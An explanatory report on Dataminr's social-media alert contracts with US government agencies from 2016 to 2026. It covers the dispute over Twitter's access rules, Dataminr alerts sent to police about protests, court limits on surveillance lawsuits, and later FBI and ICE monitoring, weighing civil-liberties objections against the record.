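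In a 12 December letter replying to the ACLU, Twitter (2016) said that Dataminr would no longer support "direct access by fusion centers" and had ended access for every account that used a fusion center's email address. The ACLU wrote that this covered all 77 centers in the country, including six in California, but neither the ACLU nor Twitter said how many centers had been using Dataminr. Police departments and other first responders could keep receiving Dataminr's news alerts.

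That left a gap, because fusion centers share information among agencies, and many of the police departments that send them information could still subscribe. The letter did not mention any ban on an officer forwarding an alert to a fusion center. The centers did lose the ability to run their own searches, which was the more intrusive part of the product because a search through years of a person's tweets reveals more than a forwarded alert about a demonstration.

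Twitter suspended Geofeedia but spent months helping Dataminr adjust its product for government customers. Twitter said it worked with developers who showed a commitment to improvement. It also owned about 5 percent of Dataminr, so it had a financial reason to prefer a compromise.

### What the Pentagon and the FBI planned to buy

On 26 August 2016, between Brennan's complaint and Rogers's, the Pentagon announced that it intended to buy 1,500 one-year Dataminr licences without competition. It estimated the price at $13.1 million, or about $8,700 each. The notice, quoted in emptywheel's *Why Is DOD Paying Dataminr $13M for Data* (2016), required alerts on "breaking developments relevant to military security", based on analysis of the complete firehose. Each alert had to include the tweet's text and ID number.

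The buyer was the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence, Marcell Lettre. At the September hearing, Lettre told senators that, as far as he knew, Twitter had not changed its position on cooperating with the intelligence community. Yet his office was planning to buy alerts drawn from Twitter's data. The blog emptywheel suggested that the policy might have loopholes. Another possibility is that Twitter cared more about who the customer was than what the software did, and so accepted alerts meant to protect troops but not a similar service for the CIA.

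In November, the FBI proposed in its notice *Social Media Awareness* (2016) to buy about 200 or more licences for a Dataminr tool that would let it "search the complete Twitter firehose, in near real-time, using customizable filters". Dataminr staff would be available 24 hours a day to help set up the filters.

The FBI's fuller price request, *Social Media Awareness and Monitoring Licenses*, became public as a court exhibit. The bureau's Counterterrorism Division wrote it and cited the growing use of Twitter by "subjects of FBI investigations" as one reason for the purchase. Agents would use the filters to find tweets relevant to the FBI's investigative programs. The contract was to start on 1 December 2016 and run for a year, with options for two more. The FBI also asked for prices on up to 10,000 licences and on an unlimited number, so it was at least considering much wider use.

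Eleven days after that planned start date, Twitter's letter to the ACLU included a statement from Dataminr. Dataminr said that the product did not give any government customer "their own direct firehose access" and did not let them export data, search raw archives of old tweets, target or profile users, analyse posts geographically, or carry out "any form of surveillance".

The FBI's description and Dataminr's are partly compatible. If an agent set a filter for the name of a terrorist group, Dataminr's software could check each new tweet and pass on the matches. The agent would have searched the firehose in an ordinary sense, but Dataminr would still hold the data, and the agent would not have searched any old tweets. The FBI could therefore get what its notice described without "direct" access or an archive.

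The FBI asked for "near real-time access to the full Twitter firehose", and its interest in the subjects of investigations suggests that it wanted to follow particular people. Filtering for a suspect's username would target a user, which Dataminr said its product could not do. The FBI may have described an older version of the tool, since Twitter wrote that Dataminr had refined its government product over the year, or Dataminr may have made the product sound more limited than it was. The notice and the request show what the FBI wanted in November, but not which filters its agents later used.

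### "News alerts" or "surveillance"

Access depended largely on how people described the product. Twitter's developer rules banned using its data "to investigate, track or surveil Twitter users". That wording is about following people, so Twitter could treat an alert about an event as news. A Twitter spokesman said other public bodies with Dataminr, including the World Health Organization, used it for "non-surveillance purposes".

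The ACLU used a broader definition. It asked platforms to refuse data to developers whose products let police monitor, among other things, the "activities of any individual or group". That standard would allow an alert about a fire but might rule out one about a march. The ACLU welcomed Dataminr's promise to stop providing surveillance tools to government, but the two may not have agreed on which alerts had to stop.

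Suppose a police officer sets up alerts for downtown Oakland. An alert arrives that 300 people are marching down Broadway, with a tweet from someone in the crowd. Nobody chose that person in advance, and the officer may only need to redirect traffic. By Twitter's definition, this is news. But the officer can also see the person's username, and after alerts about ten marches could compile a list of people who regularly attend them. A platform looking only at the software's features could not tell which use the officer intended.

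Twitter's distinction had practical effects. Fusion centers lost their own accounts, and Dataminr promised not to offer government customers archive searches or geographic analysis. Those tools are useful for investigating people but much less necessary for learning about a fire. The distinction gave less protection to people at a newsworthy event, because alerts about the event could include their posts.

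### Contracts from 2016 to 2026

The restrictions of 2016 did not stop Dataminr's government business from growing. Its main US purchases and planned purchases were:

| Date | Agency | Purchase | Status at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Department of Homeland Security | News alerts, $255,000 | In force |
| August 2016 | Defense Department | 1,500 licences for a year, about $13.1 million | Planned |
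| November 2016 | FBI | 200 or more licences, for up to three years | Planned |
| April 2020 | Air Force | Alerts for up to five years, $258.6 million | Awarded |
| August 2026 | Air Force | Alerts until June 2031, $317.8 million | Awarded |
| September 2026 | Defense Information Systems Agency | 50 licences for First Alert Advanced, with an option for 21 more | Planned |

In 2021 the FBI switched from Dataminr to ZeroFox, another company that monitors social media. Dataminr lost an important customer, but the FBI still had a monitoring tool.

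The Air Force became a much larger customer. Edwards (2020), in *Dataminr Wins $259M Air Force Push Alerts Tech Development Contract*, reported that three companies bid for the 2020 contract. The successor contract drew eight bids, according to the official notice reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. Its price is $317,806,746, of which the Air Force committed $46.5 million at the start. The Pentagon justified its 2016 purchase by arguing that only Dataminr could meet its needs, so the later competition suggests that agencies now have more suppliers to choose from.

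According to Breaking Defense's *Dataminr AI tech to go live on NATO Maven system* (2026), Dataminr's chief executive, Ted Bailey, said the new contract covers every military command and up to three million licensed users. If that many people used it, the price would be about $21 per user per year, compared with $8,700 in the 2016 plan, but many of them may never open the software. Bailey also said NATO was Dataminr's second-largest customer.

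At least some intelligence agencies now appear to have part of what Twitter withheld from them in 2016. The contract's official name is "A2 Publicly Available Information Alerting", and A2 is the Air Force's label for its intelligence staff. The NSA, whose director was "perplexed" in 2016, is part of the Defense Department, so a department-wide contract would cover it. The CIA is outside the department, and the contract does not show whether the CIA ever regained access.

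Any single platform probably has less power over Dataminr now than Twitter had. The 2016 Pentagon notice specified Twitter's firehose. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards $318M contract for Dataminr alerting services technology* quotes the solicitation for the new contract, in which the Air Force asked for "a variety of publicly available information sources". Dataminr now draws on much of the public internet and on signals from ships and aircraft. A platform could still withdraw its own posts, but the alerts would continue from other sources.

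The product has also moved closer to what Dataminr ruled out in December 2016. Alongside the new contract, Dataminr launched First Alert Advanced, a platform with "hyperlocal and hyperspecific" alerts and a historical search feature. The feature may search only past alerts, not the raw tweet archives that Dataminr had said were off limits, but government customers can again search past information as well as receive new alerts. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Dataminr, Inc. First Alert Advanced* (2026) describes a separate plan to buy licences for the platform, which suggests that the department-wide contract may not give every user all of the platform's features.

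## What were the civil-liberties objections, and what does the record since show?

In Fang's 2016 article, Lee Rowland, a senior staff attorney at the ACLU, objected to social media monitoring because private companies' algorithms could single people out for their views, race or religion, and because the government could build files on people from lawful speech alone. Fang himself objected that American police and businesses were using technology the CIA had supported for foreign intelligence. Later records support Fang's objection most clearly, since they show Dataminr alerting police to dozens of protests, many of them peaceful. They contain less evidence for Rowland's objections, and they rarely show what police did with an alert.

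### Threat scores and dossiers

Rowland worried about private companies choosing the algorithms that give someone "a so-called threat score" or make them "a person of interest". If a company's word list counted anger near "police" but not near "tax office", someone furious about a police shooting would get a worse score than someone equally furious about taxes, and neither could find out why. The company might never have intended this difference.

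Dataminr's defenders could reply that software can detect fires and shootings without analysing anyone's opinions. The Dataminr alerts that reporters have described since 2020 summarise posts about events and do not give anyone a threat score.

People still choose what monitoring software looks for. The Brennan Center's *Documents Reveal LAPD Collected Millions of Tweets from Users Nationwide* describes how the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) tried the monitoring tool ABTShield in October and November 2020. Its maker, EDGE NPD, was not on Fang's list. The police and the company chose the keywords together. The keywords for "civil unrest" included "protest", "solidarity" and "lives matter". The LAPD received nearly 2 million tweets with their usernames. It also asked the company to follow at least three accounts, two of which belonged to anti-fascist groups.

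Another category covered white nationalism, so the police were not watching only the left. But the word "solidarity" is a poor sign of danger. Rowland blamed companies' algorithms, whereas in this trial the police helped write the list.

Rowland also saw a trend toward government relying on technology companies to "build massive dossiers on people" from "nothing but constitutionally protected speech". The companies' best answer is that the posts are public, so police see nothing that other users could not. Jennifer Granick, another ACLU attorney, rejected that argument in The Intercept's *U.S. Marshals Spied on Abortion Protesters Using Dataminr*, saying there was "a world of difference" between reading some public tweets and having a service that stores, combines and searches them.

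Dataminr's marketing to police supports her argument. The company said that 30,000 people working around the clock could process only 1 percent of the data it takes in each day, The Intercept reported. At that rate, police would need 3 million people to process all of it by hand.

### Palantir and the Chamber of Commerce

Fang used an episode from 2011 to show how companies backed by the CIA could turn their technology on domestic critics. It involved Palantir, a data analysis company that was one of In-Q-Tel's earliest investments in the field. According to The Intercept, the hacker group LulzSec revealed that Palantir was negotiating over a plan to monitor labour union activists and other opponents of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Washington's biggest business lobby. Leaked emails from the now-defunct firm HBGary Federal contained the evidence. Palantir distanced itself from the plan after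 the leak.

The emails showed that monitoring was proposed but not that it took place, and Fang did not report that In-Q-Tel or the CIA knew about the proposal. Still, a company that takes In-Q-Tel's money can sell its skills to other customers for other purposes, as Geofeedia openly did. It promoted its research into Greenpeace activists, student demonstrations and campaigners for a higher minimum wage, and its customers included McDonald's and the Mall of America. Fang did not report what those two businesses searched for.

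Police might well have bought such tools without In-Q-Tel's involvement. Dataminr also sold to hedge funds and newsrooms, and Twitter was one of its investors, so it probably did not need the CIA's support to reach police departments. Fang was right about where the tools went, but the evidence that In-Q-Tel was responsible is weak.

### Rules for the CIA and limits on lawsuits

Defenders of In-Q-Tel can also point out that the CIA has rules on collecting information about Americans. Ronald Reagan issued Executive Order 12333 in 1981, and later presidents amended it. The order allows intelligence agencies to collect information about "United States persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents) only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. It also requires agencies to use the least intrusive methods feasible.

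*Central Intelligence Agency Intelligence Activities* contains the CIA's current procedures. John Brennan and the attorney general, Loretta Lynch, signed them in January 2017, nine months after Fang's article. According to The Cipher Brief, the new procedures replaced ones that were decades old.

These rules protect Americans more against wiretaps than against the collection of tweets, because the executive order says that agencies' procedures must permit them to collect publicly available information. A CIA officer would still need an authorised purpose. A 2002 report by the CIA's inspector general, which the ACLU highlighted, found that officers had "a general and widespread lack of understanding" of how to keep and share Americans' information. That review covered 1995 to 2000, so it is weak evidence about the CIA today. This defence has a larger problem, which is that the CIA's rules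 do not bind city police departments, the subject of Fang's warning.

People who fear that the government is reading their posts also find it hard to sue. After the riots of 1967 and 1968, US Army intelligence set up a system to gather data on civilians' political activity. Civilians sued, arguing that the system discouraged them from lawful speech (a "chilling effect"). In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four.

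The majority held that the mere existence of the Army's surveillance system did not give the civilians grounds to sue. They had to show "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm", as Vento (1973) summarised the test in *Constitutional Law*. Chief Justice Warren Burger did not think courts should constantly monitor the Army's surveillance, according to MTSU's *Laird v. Tatum*.

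Suppose a woman stays home from a march because she has read that police receive protesters' tweets. Under *Laird*, her fear is not enough for a lawsuit. She would have a much better case if an officer questioned her about one of her tweets. But police do not usually tell people that an alert included their post, so someone could suffer harm and be unable to trace it to the monitoring.

### Does monitoring make people hold back?

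Mary Pat Dwyer of Georgetown University told The Intercept that the more people learn about such monitoring, the less willing they may be to speak out or plan and attend protests. This is plausible but difficult to measure, because police alerts contain only the posts people wrote. Huge crowds protested in 2020, but anyone who stayed home out of fear would not appear in the alerts.

*Stop the Chill* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites research for its claim that people who feel watched online may publish fewer critical opinions, but it does not say how large the effect is. A good experiment would tell a randomly chosen group that police might read their posts, tell another group nothing, and compare what the two groups wrote.

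Some anecdotal evidence comes from Los Angeles. In L.A. TACO's *Official Emails Show That LAPD Worked With A Controversial Social Media Surveillance* (2021), Hamid Khan, an organiser with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, said that some organisers who knew about the tools had moved many of their most important conversations offline. His account suggests that monitoring changes how activists communicate, but it doesn't show how many ordinary people stay silent. Khan also said that many activists did not know about the tools, and people are unlikely to hold back because of monitoring they have never heard of.

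### The George Floyd protests

In 2020 Dataminr alerted police to protests over the killing of George Floyd, including some described as peaceful in the original tweets. The Intercept's *Police Surveilled George Floyd Protests With Help From Twitter-Affiliated Startup Dataminr* drew on alerts sent to police in Minneapolis. One included a photograph and tweet about a "peaceful protest outside US Bank Stadium", and Dataminr's staff added the block where the protesters were. Another described protesters "sitting on street in front of security officers".

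Dataminr said it did not permit customers to use First Alert for surveillance. When The Intercept showed a spokesperson, Kerry McGee, one of the tweets about protesters' location, she said Dataminr had flagged it because of traffic problems and that a local news organisation would also report a blocked intersection. That is a reasonable defence of an alert about a blocked road, but the tweet from the stadium did not mention traffic.

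A Dataminr executive, whom a source identified as Jason Wilcox, told staff that the alerts could save lives and expose police abuses. Company documents partly support him, since they list lethal force by police against protesters, and by protesters against police, among the events staff should look for. He also said that some competitors followed what a person said over time, "and we do not do that".

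The published alerts follow events, which is consistent with that claim. But they also gave police information they could use to compile files on individuals. L.A. TACO found that alerts included a user's name on the platform, profile text and follower count. According to a source, nothing in First Alert stopped police from searching the alerts they had received for terms such as "#BLM".

The LAPD told The Intercept that it had tried Dataminr but not bought it, and had not used it in connection with the protests. Earlier emails with Dataminr's Andrew Johnston (2019) confirm the trial. A detective called First Alert "a very useful tool" but wrote that the department could not afford to continue.

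Emails that L.A. TACO obtained contradict the LAPD's denial. They show that officers received dozens of posts about the protests, including tweets by one of the outlet's reporters. Dataminr sent Joshua Rubenstein, then an LAPD spokesman, a message-board post that suggested a protest at the mayor's home, and Black Lives Matter organisers held one there days later. L.A. TACO did not explain how officers were getting alerts without a contract. Whoever issued the denial may not have known about the alerts.

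The same emails contain an example of why police want the product. Early on 30 May, someone tweeted that shots had been fired in downtown Los Angeles. Dataminr sent an alert three minutes later, and an officer had it within another minute. If the tweet was accurate, those minutes could have mattered to anyone who had been shot. L.A. TACO did not report whether the tweet was accurate or whether police responded.

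In July 2020 the ACLU of Northern California (2020) and three other groups wrote to Twitter that it "must not allow its developers to do business with law enforcement". They pointed out that Twitter's policy banned developers from using its data to monitor protests. A ban on all such business would have been easier to enforce than Twitter's distinction between news and surveillance, but it would have stopped alerts about shootings. In response to The Intercept's reporting, Twitter said that First Alert complied with its policy and that using public tweets to support first responders had a "societal benefit".

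### Warning police before a protest

Dataminr told police in Washington that it could not warn them about planned protests, although it had already sent such warnings elsewhere. In emails from the D.C. Metropolitan Police Department (2020), a lieutenant wrote on 19 December 2020 that officers had found online chatter about a large protest on 6 January before Dataminr's First Alert did. The lieutenant asked for extra filters. Amy Albanese of Dataminr replied that the company "cannot alert on the planning or scheduling of protests", because its contract with the city and its agreements with social media platforms prohibited this. The company could send alerts about related threats to public safety.

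The lieutenant accepted this and explained that police were more worried about people bringing guns. On 6 January a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Critics of monitoring have to take this case seriously, because police had a good reason to want advance warning. But the ban on reporting protest plans does not seem to have been the main obstacle to getting it, since police already knew the date and Dataminr had said it could report threats.

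Seven months before Albanese's email, Dataminr had sent the LAPD the post about a protest at the mayor's home. It had also pointed Minneapolis police to a protest's Facebook page before the event began. Dataminr may have classed these as public safety alerts, but later emails make that explanation harder to accept.

Between October 2023 and April 2024, Dataminr alerted the LAPD to more than 50 protests, including at least a dozen before they happened, according to emails The Intercept obtained. Many of the protests concerned the war in Gaza. Some alerts came through feeds with names such as "LA demonstrations", so the LAPD was apparently using the product to follow protests in general. On 12 October 2023, a Dataminr account manager also emailed three officers about a protest planned for two days later at the Israeli consulate, with a link to a professor's tweet.

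Dataminr had previously said that all First Alert users could receive the same alerts. A personal email to three officers does not fit that description well. Dataminr also sent a protest's time and place, which Albanese had said it could not do. Dataminr's contracts may have differed between cities or changed after 2020, but X, formerly Twitter, kept its ban on monitoring protests. X and Dataminr did not respond when The Intercept asked about the contradiction.

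Advance notice does not necessarily harm protesters, since police can use it to close roads or keep opposing groups apart. Local media described the consulate protest as peaceful, with many police nearby. The emails do not show whether the alerts affected how police handled that protest or any other. Police in Southern California made hundreds of arrests at pro-Palestinian protests over the following two years, but no published record connects an arrest to a Dataminr alert.

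### The US Marshals and abortion-rights rallies

In 2022 Dataminr sent similar alerts to the US Marshals Service, the federal agency that protects courts and judges. The alerts covered dozens of protests, many for abortion rights, after news leaked that the Supreme Court was about to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision protecting abortion. Some came before the protests began.

The Marshals had a good reason to want some of the alerts. In June 2022 police arrested an armed man near Justice Brett Kavanaugh's home after he threatened to kill the justice, and several alerts concerned protests at or near justices' homes. Other alerts had little to do with protecting judges. One morning the agency received five updates in 47 minutes about a protest at a Manhattan church more than a mile from the nearest courthouse.

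The Marshals' searches seem to have been too broad rather than aimed at supporters of abortion rights. They used topics such as "SCOTUS Mentions" and "Public Safety Critical Events", and picked up comments praising a Republican governor, criticising Donald Trump, and, from a fan of the actor Timothée Chalamet, saying "i would destroy the met gala". Broad searches avoid favouring one side, but they send police far more lawful speech.

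The agency identified nearly 5,000 pages of relevant records and released about 800, so the unreleased pages could change this account. The agency did not comment, and what it did with the alerts is unknown. Dataminr said that First Alert "fully complies with Twitter's policies" and helps first responders reach emergencies faster.

### Oversight of the FBI

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, has examined how the FBI uses public and commercially available information. Its report, *Use of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025), supports part of each side's argument. The board's staff called such information "among the least intrusive means of investigation", but wrote that collecting it posed "some risk to privacy and civil liberties", especially after an agency combines it with other data.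 Board members did not vote on these findings.

FBI rules address Rowland's concern about dossiers. Agents may keep information about an American's lawful speech only if it is logically related to an authorised investigation, collecting it does not materially interfere with the person's rights, and they use the least intrusive reasonable method. Even to search public posts, they need "a rational reason" connected to a crime or a national security threat.

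The safeguards have gaps, however. The FBI can open an assessment, its lowest level of inquiry, without any particular factual evidence, and agents can then run automated searches of public information. The FBI does not audit every search. It says that doing so would require vendors to store the searches permanently, which would create another privacy risk. Supervisors review case files instead, so they could miss an improper search that an agent never recorded.

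The public version also omits the details of three tools that carry greater privacy risks, including ZeroFox, the FBI's replacement for Dataminr. It does show that the FBI gives ZeroFox search terms and the company runs the searches. Rowland's concern about private companies' algorithms therefore still applies, although outsiders cannot check how ZeroFox's algorithms work.

### Federal monitoring in 2025 and 2026

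Immigration and Customs Enforcement's (ICE) plans come closer to what Rowland feared than anything in the Dataminr records. In early 2025 The Intercept reported that the agency wanted contractors to find "negative" discussion of it online. In a later work statement, ICE asked for daily summaries of criticism and for software that rated posts as positive, neutral or negative, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). In September 2025 ICE hired a Virginia company, Amivero, under an order worth up to $8.19 million. YAC News does not link Amivero to In-Q-Tel.

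Citing an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, YAC News also reports that contractors for the ICE office in charge of the monitoring prepare dossiers on people they flag, which can include a person's workplace, Social Security number and criminal history. Agents from that office have tracked critics to their homes. People targeted in these ways could show a court a more specific harm than the plaintiffs in *Laird* could. The monitoring has already prompted a First Amendment lawsuit (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*).

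The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, denies conducting mass surveillance and says its officers face coordinated violence. It cited an 8,000 percent rise in death threats but would not say how many threats there were. The rise could have been from two threats to 162, or from 100 to 8,100. Either total would justify investigating the people who made the threats, but would not explain why ICE needs a daily summary of criticism.

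Local agencies also continue to read political posts. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a Philadelphia fusion center's bulletin about opponents of AI data centers. The bulletin listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of risk from violent extremists. Its examples included a post expressing a desire to "burn down" data centers, which police could reasonably look into, but also a Facebook meme. The center acknowledged in the bulletin that it had no specific information about plans to attack data centers in the area.

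Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to ban law enforcement agencies that receive federal money from using AI to score the sentiment of whole populations' posts. The ban could cover ICE's ratings of posts and the kind of scoring that Geofeedia sold. It would probably not stop most of the Dataminr alerts in the police records, because software can report that a protest will start at noon without scoring anyone's opinion of it.
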